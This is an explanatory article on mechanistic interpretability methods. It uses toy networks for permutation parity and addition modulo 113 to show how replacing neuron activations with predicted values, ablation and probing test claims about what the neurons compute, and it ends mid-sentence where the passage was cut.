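# Testing whether neurons compute the quantities attributed to them

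## What it means for neurons to compute a quantity

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the weights and internal activity of a trained neural network to work out which algorithm it carries out. They often conclude that a group of neurons computes a particular quantity, such as the cosine of a sum or the entries of a matrix. A researcher can test such a claim by replacing each neuron's value, on every input, with the exact value it would have if the claim were true, then running the rest of the network to see whether its answers improve or worsen. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did this to a network that multiplies permutations, and its loss fell by 70%.

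How much such a result shows depends on what "compute" means, and researchers use the word for claims of very different strength. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with access to a network can account for all of its behaviour in terms of vectors and weights. The open question is when a simpler description, in terms people understand, is faithful to those details.

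### A network with one hidden layer

The network of Chughtai and colleagues takes two items, a and b, from a set of 120 and must output a third item, c, from the same set. Each input is a one-hot vector, a list of 120 numbers with a 1 at the item's position and 0 everywhere else. Separate matrices of learned weights for a and b turn these lists into embeddings of 256 numbers each. Another layer of weights combines the resulting 512 numbers into 128 sums, one for each neuron in the hidden layer.

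Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and called these sums pre-activations. Up to this point the network has only multiplied by weights and added, so a neuron's pre-activation is always a sum L(a) + R(b), where L(a) depends only on a and R(b) only on b. The neuron then applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, to produce its activation. Since ReLU is the only nonlinear step before the output, anything in the activations that depends on a and b jointly must come from ReLU.

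A last matrix, the unembedding, takes weighted sums of the 128 activations to produce 120 logits, one score for each possible answer. The unembedding is this network's readout, the part that turns the neurons' activations into an output; in a deeper network the readout includes every later layer. To score the network, one converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over inputs. A network that spread its probability evenly over 120 answers would have a loss of ln 120, about 4.79. The trained network has a loss of 2.38 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9998% for the correct answer.

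### Permutations and parity

The 120 items are the permutations of five objects, but three objects are enough to show how permutations work. A row of cards A B C can be arranged in six ways, and each permutation can be named after the row it produces: ABC (no change), BAC, CBA, ACB, BCA and CAB. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other, starting with the one on the right. The product BAC·CBA first swaps the outer cards, giving C B A, and then swaps the cards in the first two places, giving B C A. The opposite order gives C A B, so the order of multiplication matters.

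Any permutation can be made by repeatedly swapping two cards. The number of swaps can vary, since one can always swap a pair and swap it back, but for a given permutation it is always even or always odd. With three cards, ABC, BCA and CAB are even, and BAC, CBA and ACB are odd. The sign of a permutation is +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and sign(ab) = sign(a) × sign(b). For five objects, knowing the sign of ab rules out 60 of the 120 possible answers but doesn't distinguish among the other 60.

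### A group of neurons and its attributed quantity

To find groups of neurons, a researcher records each neuron's activation on all 14,400 input pairs and checks what it varies with. Chughtai and colleagues sorted the 128 neurons of their main network this way. Seven vary only with signs, 119 vary with the entries of certain 4 × 4 matrices, and two never fire. The researcher then attributes a quantity to a group, which means claiming that the group holds that quantity. The quantity attributed to the seven neurons is the sign of the product ab.

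Let s = sign(a) and t = sign(b). Up to a positive constant, two of these seven neurons compute ReLU(s + t), two compute ReLU(−s − t), two compute ReLU(s − t), and one computes ReLU(−s + t). With the constants set to 1, their activations are as follows.

| a | b | ab | ReLU(s + t) | ReLU(−s − t) | ReLU(s − t) | ReLU(−s + t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | even | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | even | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
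| even | odd | odd | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| odd | even | odd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### Four claims about the same neurons

The claim that these neurons "compute the parity of the product" could mean any of four things: their activations correlate with that parity (correlation); a weighted sum of their activations gives it exactly (decodability); the readout uses it to choose an answer (use); or the neurons produce it from a and b by a stated method, here by adding and subtracting two signs and applying ReLU (method).

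Measuring correlation requires only recorded activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is the share of an activation's variation across inputs that a proposed formula reproduces. On the four rows of the table, ReLU(s + t) equals ½(1 + s + t + st), so the sign of a, the sign of b and the sign of the product each account for exactly one third of the variance. Chughtai and colleagues measured 33.3% for each. The neurons correlate equally strongly with the parities of a, b and ab, so the correlations give no reason to prefer one attribution over the other two.

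Decodability concerns the group of neurons as a whole. Adding the first two neuron columns of the table and subtracting the last two gives 2 when ab is even and −2 when it is odd, which equals 2st with no separate s or t terms. (*A Toy Model of Universality* prints the formula with plus signs throughout, but the identity requires the two minus signs.) In larger networks nobody can find such a sum by inspection, so researchers train a probe instead. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure, in which researchers run the original network, collect its internal activations, and train a separate classifier to predict the property of interest from them. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about the property.

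A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. One trained on words may memorise which word has which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard precaution, a control task with random labels. If the probe also does well on that task, its success is little evidence of anything interesting. The parity example has a subtler problem. The activation of any neuron of the form ReLU(αs + βt) contains the product st with coefficient (|α + β| − |α − β|)/4, which is nonzero whenever α and β are both nonzero. A few such neurons with sufficiently varied weights will therefore make the parity of ab linearly decodable, whether or not anything downstream needs it. Decodability does give some information about location, since no weighted sum of s and t equals st and the parity of the product is therefore not linearly available before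 the ReLU, but it gives no information about purpose. Neuroscientists know this problem well. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful decoder could classify images from activity in the retina, although image classification is not the retina's main purpose.

Showing that a network uses a quantity requires intervention, which means changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the activations that varies with the sign of ab, and the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0009. When they removed the parts that vary with a alone or with b alone, the loss did not change. The signs of a, b and ab are equally prominent in the seven neurons, but the readout uses only the sign of ab. Even without it, the network assigns a probability of about 99.9% to the correct answer, because the other 119 neurons account for most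 of its performance.

The gap between decodability and use also appears in tasks other than permutations. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict closing brackets in nested sequences. A probe could recover the nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions it had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one connection from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by 0.014. Further interventions showed that the depth directions help determine which positions the network draws information from, so it would be too strong to call depth unused, even though the network can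 predict brackets just as accurately without those directions.

Information can also be decodable from a language model without strongly affecting its output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models (2026)*, the relation between a concept and its parent category is linearly decodable in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the decoded directions only weakly control the words the model predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks (2021)* compares probing with interventions and finds that only a small number of locations hold the probed information in a way that affects the output.

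Interventions can also suggest that a network uses a quantity that probes decode poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts black shapes. In its final layers, probes read the count from the image patches that contain shapes with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches' activations from one image to another had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but transplanting a single shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A further experiment makes it doubtful that the network was using the count encoded in those activations. When the source image held three shapes and the target held only the rectangle, transplanting the rectangle's activations moved the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. The activations influence the count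 without carrying it accurately. To show that neurons use a quantity, an experiment must therefore show both that they affect the output and that they do so because of that quantity. An intervention that merely disturbs the neurons supports only the first claim.

Replacing a value with a wrong one is more informative than removing it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three criteria for representation, which they trace to earlier work by Harding. A part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns the third criterion into an experiment that patches in activations from an input with the property and checks whether the network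 becomes more likely to treat the current input as having it. For the parity neurons, one would take a pair whose product is even and impose the activation pattern for an odd product. If the readout uses parity, the logits of the 60 odd permutations should rise relative to those of the 60 even ones.

None of this determines how the network computes the parity. Two neurons can replace four, because ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s) is 2 when the signs differ and 0 when they agree, so subtracting it from 1 gives st. Geiger and colleagues use this construction in the first layer of a worked example that decides whether two objects are the same. With suitable weights, a readout would receive the same parity from either arrangement. A computer program could also compose the two permutations and then count swaps, without finding the sign of a or b.

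Evidence about how neurons compute a quantity must come from the weights that feed them and from interventions on their inputs. If the neurons multiply two signs, then reversing the contribution of a's sign to every pre-activation should reverse the parity they encode. Geiger, Harding and Icard generalise this requirement. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if there is a suitable translation between the two such that changing the network and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the change and running the algorithm. Researchers disagree about how permissive the translation may be, since a loose enough one would let almost any network count as implementing almost any algorithm.

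### Group representations and irreps

So far, "representation" has had its usual machine learning meaning, a pattern of activations that carries information about something. In mathematics, the word has a different meaning that concerns groups. Chughtai and colleagues, whose work involves both meanings, distinguish them in a footnote. A group is a set with an associative rule for multiplying any two elements to get an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it multiplies unchanged, and every element has an inverse that multiplies with it to give the identity. The six permutations of A B C form a group, as do the rotations that carry a regular polygon onto itself.

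A group representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. For the polygon, it assigns the rotation by an angle θ the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). A quarter turn of a square has the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and multiplying that matrix by itself gives the matrix for a half turn, with rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1). When the matrices for θ and φ are multiplied, the top left entry is cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ, which equals cos(θ + φ). So neurons that hold the cosine of a sum hold an entry of a matrix in a group representation.

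The sign is also a group representation, with a 1 × 1 matrix, +1 or −1, for each permutation. In a larger one, each permutation of A B C rearranges the three coordinates of a vector, which takes a 3 × 3 matrix. This group representation splits into smaller ones because rearranging a vector with three equal coordinates leaves it unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 2 × 2 matrices, which describe the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle and do not split further. A group representation that cannot be split is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. The six permutations have three irreps: the sign, the 2 × 2 matrices, and the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to everything. For five objects, the same construction turns 5 × 5 matrices into 4 × 4 ones, known as the standard irrep. The 16 entries of the standard irrep's matrix for ab are the quantity that Chughtai and colleagues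 attribute to the 119 remaining neurons.

### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a part of a group that is a group in its own right. The even permutations ABC, BCA and CAB form one, since a product of even permutations is even. ABC and BAC form another, consisting of the permutations that leave the third card in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. With the fixed element on the left, the subgroup {ABC, BAC} has three cosets:

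- {ABC, BAC}, the permutations that put C in third place
- {ACB, BCA}, those that put C in second place
- {CBA, CAB}, those that put C in first place

With the fixed element on the right, the cosets are {ABC, BAC}, {ACB, CAB} and {CBA, BCA}. Both members of each coset have the same card in third place, which is C, B and A respectively. In either case, the cosets are equal in size and together cover the whole group without overlap.

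The even permutations have two cosets, themselves and the odd permutations, and the left and right cosets are the same. The cosets containing a and b determine which coset contains ab. The division into three left cosets does not have this property. CBA and CAB are in the same left coset, but CBA·CBA is ABC and CAB·CBA is ACB, which are in different left cosets.

"The sign irrep of ab" and "the coset of the even permutations that contains ab" both describe whether ab is even or odd, so for the seven parity neurons the choice between them is only a choice of words. The choice matters for the other neurons. Stander and colleagues describe those neurons in networks of the same design by the cosets to which a and b belong, and they dispute that the neurons multiply matrices at all.

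A replacement test changes the activations and nothing before them. *Causal Abstraction* defines this as a hard intervention, which replaces the rule that would have set a variable with a fixed value. For each input, the researcher calculates the value that the attributed quantity should have and passes it to the readout in place of what the neurons produced from a and b. If the loss then stays low, or falls by 70%, which of the four claims has the experiment tested: correlation, decodability, use or method?

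## Replacing activations with predicted values and scoring the result

The answer depends on what the researcher inserts, what they leave in place and how they score the result. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why. It takes two permutations, a and b, and classifies their product as "even" or "odd". Its hidden layer is the two-neuron arrangement described earlier, ReLU(s(a) − s(b)) and ReLU(s(b) − s(a)), where s is the sign of a permutation. As before, subtracting the sum of the two activations from 1 gives a value v equal to s(ab), which is 1 if the product is even and −1 if it is odd. The readout gives "even" a logit of 5v and "odd" a logit of −5v.

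With two answers, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the correct answer's logit minus the other one. If the neurons worked perfectly, the margin would be 10 on every input and the loss about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose training has left some noise. Of four test inputs, two have even products, and the sum is exactly 0 for each. The other two have odd products, and noise makes their sums 1.8 and 2.2 instead of 2. The margins on the odd products are then 8 and 12, and their mean loss is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴.

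### The procedure

A researcher who believes that the sum equals 1 − s(ab) can test the claim in five steps:

1. Run the network on an input and record the activations, the logits and the loss.
2. Compute the predicted value outside the network, from the input alone. Here that means multiplying the two signs, which gives a predicted sum of 0 for an even product and 2 for an odd one.
3. Run the network again as far as the chosen neurons and overwrite their activations with the predicted value.
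4. Continue the forward pass from there, with every weight as it was.
5. Repeat this for all the inputs and compare the loss, the accuracy and the outputs with those of the original network.

Replacing 1.8 and 2.2 with 2 lowers the mean loss on the odd products by 73%, to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Accuracy stays at 100%.

Accuracy is the least sensitive of the three measures. If no logit moves by more than ε, an answer with a margin above 2ε cannot change. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this fact to bound how often a network and a simplified copy of it give different answers. In the example, the replacement moves each logit by at most 1 and the smallest margin is 8, so accuracy could not have changed.

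The loss also depends on what counts as the right output. Replacing activations can lower the loss measured against the correct answers, but not the loss measured against the original network's output probabilities, because no altered network can match those better than the original does. The usual measure of the second kind is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. On the two odd products, the replacement that cuts the loss against the correct answers by 73% also shifts the output probabilities away from the original's, with a mean KL divergence of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) illustrates the difference with a network that finds a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise to it. A description of the answer without the noise is enough to explain how the network performs the task,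 but not to explain its outputs.

Testing a neuron only on the inputs that activate it most, which are the ones that suggested the claim, can miss most of its effect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn. On average, the 100 images (out of 50,000) that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on loss and accuracy.

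### Whole activations, components and surrogates

In the simplest form of the test, the researcher overwrites whole activations, as in the example. This erases everything the neurons held, including noise and any information the claim leaves out. If the readout depended on that information, the loss rises.

A second form keeps part of each activation and discards the rest. "Part" can mean two things, one of which is certain terms in a formula for the activation. With s for s(a) and t for s(b), the first neuron equals ½(1 + s − t − st) and the second equals ½(1 − s + t − st). Keeping only the constant and the product st sets both neurons to ½(1 − st), which is 1 for an odd product and 0 for an even one. Their sum is still 2 or 0, so the loss is the same as with whole predicted activations. Without the constant, v would be 0 on every odd product, and the network's output there would be no better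 than chance.

"Part" can also mean a direction in the space of activations. The readout in the example responds only to the sum of the two neurons, so a researcher can keep the sum and remove the difference. This turns activations of 1.8 and 0 into 0.9 and 0.9. The sum is still 1.8 and the noise remains, so the loss does not change. Such a projection tests where the readout gets its information, but not what that information is, because it inserts no predicted value. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used both methods on a network that adds numbers. They restricted each neuron to the terms that mattered under their theory, and separately projected the activations onto the directions that the readout used.

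Both methods can produce activations that never occur naturally. In the example, one neuron is always off, but after either operation both are on for odd products. This readout doesn't distinguish these cases because it only adds the two activations. A later neuron that fired when the first activation exceeded 1 would respond differently, and the test would also measure that response. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that, in deeper networks, changing the activations along a few directions can alter behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway.

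The third form uses a surrogate when nobody has an exact formula. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron in an image classifier as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled". A separate image model estimates the probability that each concept is present. The rescaled weighted sum of these probabilities then replaces the neuron's activation.

A surrogate can fail even when the claim about the neurons is right. Suppose the parity neurons do hold the parity, but their surrogate makes one mistake in 1,000 odd products and inserts 0 instead of 2. The margin on that input becomes −10 and its loss about 10, which raises the mean loss on odd products from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.01, about 59 times as much. To tell whether the surrogate or the claim is wrong, the researcher has to check the surrogate separately against the quantity it is supposed to supply.

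### How ablation differs

Ablation also overwrites activations, but with values that contain no information about the current input. It shows whether the network needs the neurons' information, while a replacement test shows whether the predicted part of that information is enough. Chughtai and colleagues use both, first excluding a component and then restricting the network to it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes zero ablation, which inserts 0, and mean ablation, which inserts the neuron's average over a dataset. Resample ablation inserts the activation from another, randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, inserts whichever constant gives the lowest loss. These are the results for the parity network, with the mean and the optimal constant calculated over all four inputs and the loss measured against the correct answers:

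| Intervention | Sum passed to the readout | Mean loss, even products | Mean loss, odd products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, or 1.8 and 2.2 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Predicted values | 0 or 2 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.0 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Resample ablation | sum from a random input | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Optimal ablation | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

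A network that gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Mean ablation produces exactly this loss, as expected, because it removes the network's only information about parity. In this network a sum of 0 signals an even product, so zero ablation sends that signal to the readout on every input and makes it confidently wrong on every odd product. Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of information and "spoofing" for the insertion of misleading information. Resample ablation causes spoofing half the time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which averages activations, from resample ablation, which averages effects. The results differ here because the average of the four sums is a neutral 1, whereas inserting the sums one at a time gives an average loss of 5.0.

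Mean ablation is neutral here only because even and odd products are equally common. If three quarters of the products were even, the mean sum and v would both be 0.5, and the average loss would be about 1.26. The best constant would be about 0.89, which gives "even" a probability of three quarters and a loss of about 0.56. Both constants delete all information about the individual input, so the extra 0.70 of loss comes entirely from spoofing.

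Li and Janson found that spoofing by the replacement value can account for most of a typical component's apparent importance in real networks. They tested the language model GPT-2-small on sentences in which it has to name the person who receives an object, and measured loss against the model's own predictions. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss 33.0% as much as mean ablation did, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation.

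The dataset used for the mean also determines what mean ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If the researcher averaged over odd products alone, the mean sum would be 2, and mean-ablating the neurons on those products would lower the loss by 73%. This is the same intervention as the replacement test, but a researcher who treated it as an ablation would conclude that the network performs better without the neurons. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* notes that researchers often don't state such choices explicitly, nor the replacement value and the metric.

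Li and Janson also propose extending optimal ablation to test whether a component only sorts inputs into k classes. The test finds k constants and gives each input whichever constant works best for it. Parity neurons should pass with k = 2, but passing would not show that they assign the two values according to parity. A replacement test is stricter because the claim being tested determines which value each input receives.

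### Coefficients from theory or from the activations

A claim such as "this neuron computes cos(w(a+b))" rarely specifies the size of the activation, and usually cannot, because a ReLU network has no preferred scale. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes its activation but not the network's outputs. This can mislead methods that rely on raw activations. Asiaee rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared which ones a variance-based method kept. The selections for equivalent networks overlapped no more than random selections would, while those from a method based on changes in the logits were identical every time.

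The scale therefore has to come from somewhere else. In the parity network it comes from the readout, whose formula v = 1 − sum works as intended only if the sum is 0 or 2. More often, researchers fit coefficients to the recorded activations, usually by least squares, which minimises the squared difference between the formula and the data. Fitting a scale and a constant tests only the pattern of the predicted values, whereas deriving the values from theory also tests their size.

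The choice between the theoretical and fitted values can determine whether the loss rises or falls. Suppose the noise in the parity network is not centred on 2, and the sums on the two odd products are 2.0 and 2.4. Their mean loss is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Replacing both sums with the theoretical value, 2, nearly doubles the loss to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Using the fitted value, 2.2, instead lowers the original loss by 73% to 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. The neurons encode parity in both cases, but the theoretical value is too small, so a researcher who saw only the rise in loss might wrongly reject the claim about parity.

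Fitting can instead make a test too easy. The formula α + βs + γt + δst has four coefficients, and there are only four combinations of signs, so it can reproduce any function of the two signs. If a researcher fits all four coefficients and the network still works, they have shown that the neurons depend on the signs of a and b, but not that the product st is what matters. Setting β and γ to zero makes the test specific to the product. Nanda and colleagues made a similar distinction by first replacing neurons with fitted polynomials and then keeping only the terms that depend on the sum of the two inputs.

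The result also depends on what the fit optimises. Coefficients chosen to match the activations stay close to what the network does, but those chosen to minimise the loss may not. In the parity network, minimising the loss would make the coefficients grow without limit, because a larger v always gives a larger margin. Oikarinen and Weng chose a scale and a shift that kept the loss on each input close to its original value. They fitted both on 10% of the images and calculated the final score on a separate 20%, so that the fitted values could not overfit the test images.

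### The normalised score

A change in loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much the neurons matter. Oikarinen and Weng therefore divide it by the change under mean ablation:

score = 1 − Σ |L(replaced) − L(original)| / Σ |L(mean-ablated) − L(original)|

Each sum runs over all the inputs. A score of 1 means the replacement left the loss on every input unchanged, and 0 means it did no better than inserting the mean. The score can also be negative.

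In the parity network, inserting the predicted values changes the four losses by a total of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.77 for mean ablation, so the score is 0.9999. Because the score uses absolute values, an improvement counts as a departure from the original, and the 73% fall in loss slightly lowers the score. Without absolute values, the score would be just above 1, and a rise in loss on one input could cancel a fall on another.

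The score can be high despite a large error when mean ablation is very damaging. Inserting 1.5 instead of 2 on the odd products raises their mean loss to 0.0067, about 39 times the original, yet the score is still 0.995. Spoofing makes this worse by inflating the score's denominator, which brings every replacement's score closer to 1.

The score misleads in a different way when the neurons hardly matter. Suppose other neurons already give every input a margin of 10, and these two add only 0.01 × v × s(ab). Mean ablation now changes the loss by an average of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ per input. Inserting the same predicted values as before gives a score of 0.90, which looks like good evidence that the claim captures something important, even though deleting the neurons would make almost no difference. The score is also fragile, because an unrelated disturbance that added one millionth to each loss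 change in the numerator would lower it from 0.90 to about −1.3.

Single neurons in large networks often have effects this small. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that deactivating one neuron in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, produced loss changes near zero that noise easily dominated. Its experiment instead ranked the neurons in each layer by estimated impact and deactivated them in groups of 50 ranks across all layers. The highest-ranked group changed the loss 159 times as much as the middle-ranked ones. Averaging normalised scores over thousands of single neurons gives high-ranked and middle-ranked neurons the same weight, so the average is a poor measure of how much of the network's behaviour the claims explain. Reporting the denominator alongside each score would show which neurons are worth explaining.

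### Why the loss can fall

Replacing activations with predicted values can improve the network even if the neurons already compute the attributed quantity, possibly because this removes noise. The loss f(m) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, has second derivative eᵐ/(1 + eᵐ)², which is always positive, so the loss is convex. Reducing the margin therefore raises the loss more than an equal increase lowers it. In the parity network, lowering the margin from 10 to 8 adds 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to the loss, while raising it from 10 to 12 subtracts only 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. The noise is unbiased, since 1.8 and 2.2 average 2, but it still raises the average loss. Replacing both values with their average removes this increase.

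The size of the fall depends almost entirely on the noise in the margin. When margins are large, f(m) is close to e⁻ᵐ, so noise that moves the margin up or down by d with equal probability multiplies the mean loss by cosh d = (eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ)/2. With d = 2 this is 3.76, and removing the noise lowers the loss by 1 − 1/3.76, or 73%. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the fall is 1 − e^(−σ²/2), so a standard deviation of about 1.55 gives a fall of 70%. If the typical margin is 10 or more, noise of this size may cause no wrong answers.

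The argument extends to networks with more than two answers, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits. It applies directly when the readout computes each logit as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If the readout contains further nonlinear layers, the loss may not be convex in the activations, and removing unbiased noise can increase the loss.

The same effect also follows from Asiaee's analysis of replacement, which approximates the change in loss from a small change δ in an activation as gδ + ½Hδ², where g is the slope of the loss at the original activation and H is its curvature. Suppose the original activation is the predicted value plus unbiased noise of variance σ², so that replacement subtracts the noise. Where the loss curves upwards, the slope is higher above the predicted value and lower below it, so the first term averages about −Hσ². The second averages ½Hσ², so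 the loss falls by about ½Hσ² on average. This holds only for small noise. With noise of ±0.2 in the parity network, the approximation gives a rise of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the loss on odd products, but the loss actually falls by 1.25 × 10⁻⁴.

Scale can also lower the loss, independently of accuracy. Making v 10% larger than its exact value, which on odd products means inserting 2.1 instead of 2, raises the margin from 10 to 11 and cuts the loss by a further 63%, to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 90% below the original network's loss, even though the inserted value is less exact. On even products, the same change would require a sum of −0.1, which no pair of ReLU neurons could produce. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the inserted values are closer to what the neurons compute, or even that the neurons could have produced them.

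Trained networks often leave room for this kind of improvement. Chughtai and colleagues note that multiplying a whole circuit in their network by a constant greater than 1 would reduce the loss but require larger weights. They trained the network with weight decay, which penalises large weights, so training had to balance a lower loss against smaller weights. This penalty does not apply to predicted values inserted directly into the activations. The 70% fall in loss that Chughtai and colleagues report could therefore have come from removing noise, changing the scale or both.

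A researcher can separate the two causes with additional runs. They can measure the effect of noise by replacing each activation with its average over all inputs that share the same predicted value. In the parity network, this inserts 2 on odd products without taking the number from the theory. They can measure the effect of scale by multiplying the predicted values by several constants and plotting the loss, or by rescaling them to match the average size of the original activations. When Oikarinen and Weng measure neuron importance, they reduce the influence of overall scale by calibrating the temperature, a number that divides all the logits, before calculating the loss. Calibration works less well for small networks that answer every input correctly, because lowering the temperature always lowers their loss, so no best temperature exists.

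## Sines and cosines in a network that adds modulo 113

The permutation study by Chughtai and colleagues built on earlier work by Nanda and colleagues, who analyzed a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Nanda and colleagues attributed sines and cosines of the sum to the network's neurons, then altered the neurons' activations in several ways. One replacement cut the loss by 77%, and one removal made the network perform worse than a uniform guess.

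The network is a one-layer transformer. It reads three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. Four attention heads copy information about a and b to that position, in proportions that depend on the input. The result feeds 512 ReLU neurons, and a final set of weights turns their activations into 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. For thousands of passes through the training data, it answered correctly only on pairs it had seen before it generalised. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The final test loss is 2.41 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 4.73 for a uniform guess.

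The attention heads also feed into the logits directly, through a connection that skips the neurons. Setting this connection to zero raised the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ and left accuracy unchanged, so Nanda and colleagues ignored it. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the 512 neuron activations.

### The claimed algorithm

Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to a number n adds exactly k full turns to the angle wn, so the sine and cosine of wn depend only on the remainder of n. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does the following:

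1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The readout gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
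4. It adds up these scores over five "key" frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Only the second step multiplies quantities that vary with the input. In the third step, each logit has a fixed c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) are weights.

For example, 110 + 5 is 115, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 113. For k = 14, w is about 44.60 degrees. The cosine and sine of 110w are −0.6922 and −0.7217, and those of 5w are −0.7312 and −0.6821. The identities in the second step give 0.5062 − 0.4923 = 0.0139 for the cosine of the sum and 0.5277 + 0.4722 = 0.9999 for the sine, which match the cosine and sine of 2w. In the third step, the answer 2 scores 0.0139² + 0.9999², which is 1.

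However, the answer 10 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.60 degrees make almost one full turn. Any frequency used alone has this weakness. Since 113 is prime, changing k only changes the order in which the possible answers receive the same 113 scores, so the runner-up always gets 0.998. But different frequencies have different runners-up. At k = 35 the answer 10 scores −0.990, and over all five frequencies, weighted equally, it scores about 1.4 while the correct answer scores 5.

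### From the readout back to the neurons

Nanda and colleagues first found that the readout's weights vary with c almost entirely as waves at the five key frequencies. The readout therefore takes only ten weighted sums of the activations, two for each frequency, and multiplies one of each pair by cos(wc) and the other by sin(wc). The part of the weight matrix that this description omits has less than 0.55% of the full matrix's norm.

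If the claim is right, the ten sums should be multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The cosine sum for k = 14 is 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb) plus smaller terms, and a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) explains 93.2% of its variance. For the other nine sums, the figure is between 93.5% and 98.2%. This is stronger evidence of decodability than a probe would give, because the network's own weights decode the quantity.

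Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation by a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency. The polynomial has nine terms: a constant, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb), and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. It explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). Unlike the four-coefficient formula for the parity neurons, this polynomial cannot fit an arbitrary set of activations, so a good fit was not guaranteed.

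The fits sort the 433 neurons into clusters by frequency. For example, the k = 14 cluster has 44 neurons, and their output weights contain only the sine and cosine of wc at that frequency. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up by Nanda and Lieberum (2022), also mentions a cluster with no particular frequency. The neurons in that cluster fire on every input, so ReLU has no effect on them. The write-up does not determine their purpose.

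Nanda and Lieberum write out one neuron in full. Its frequency is 42, and this formula explains over 90% of its variance:

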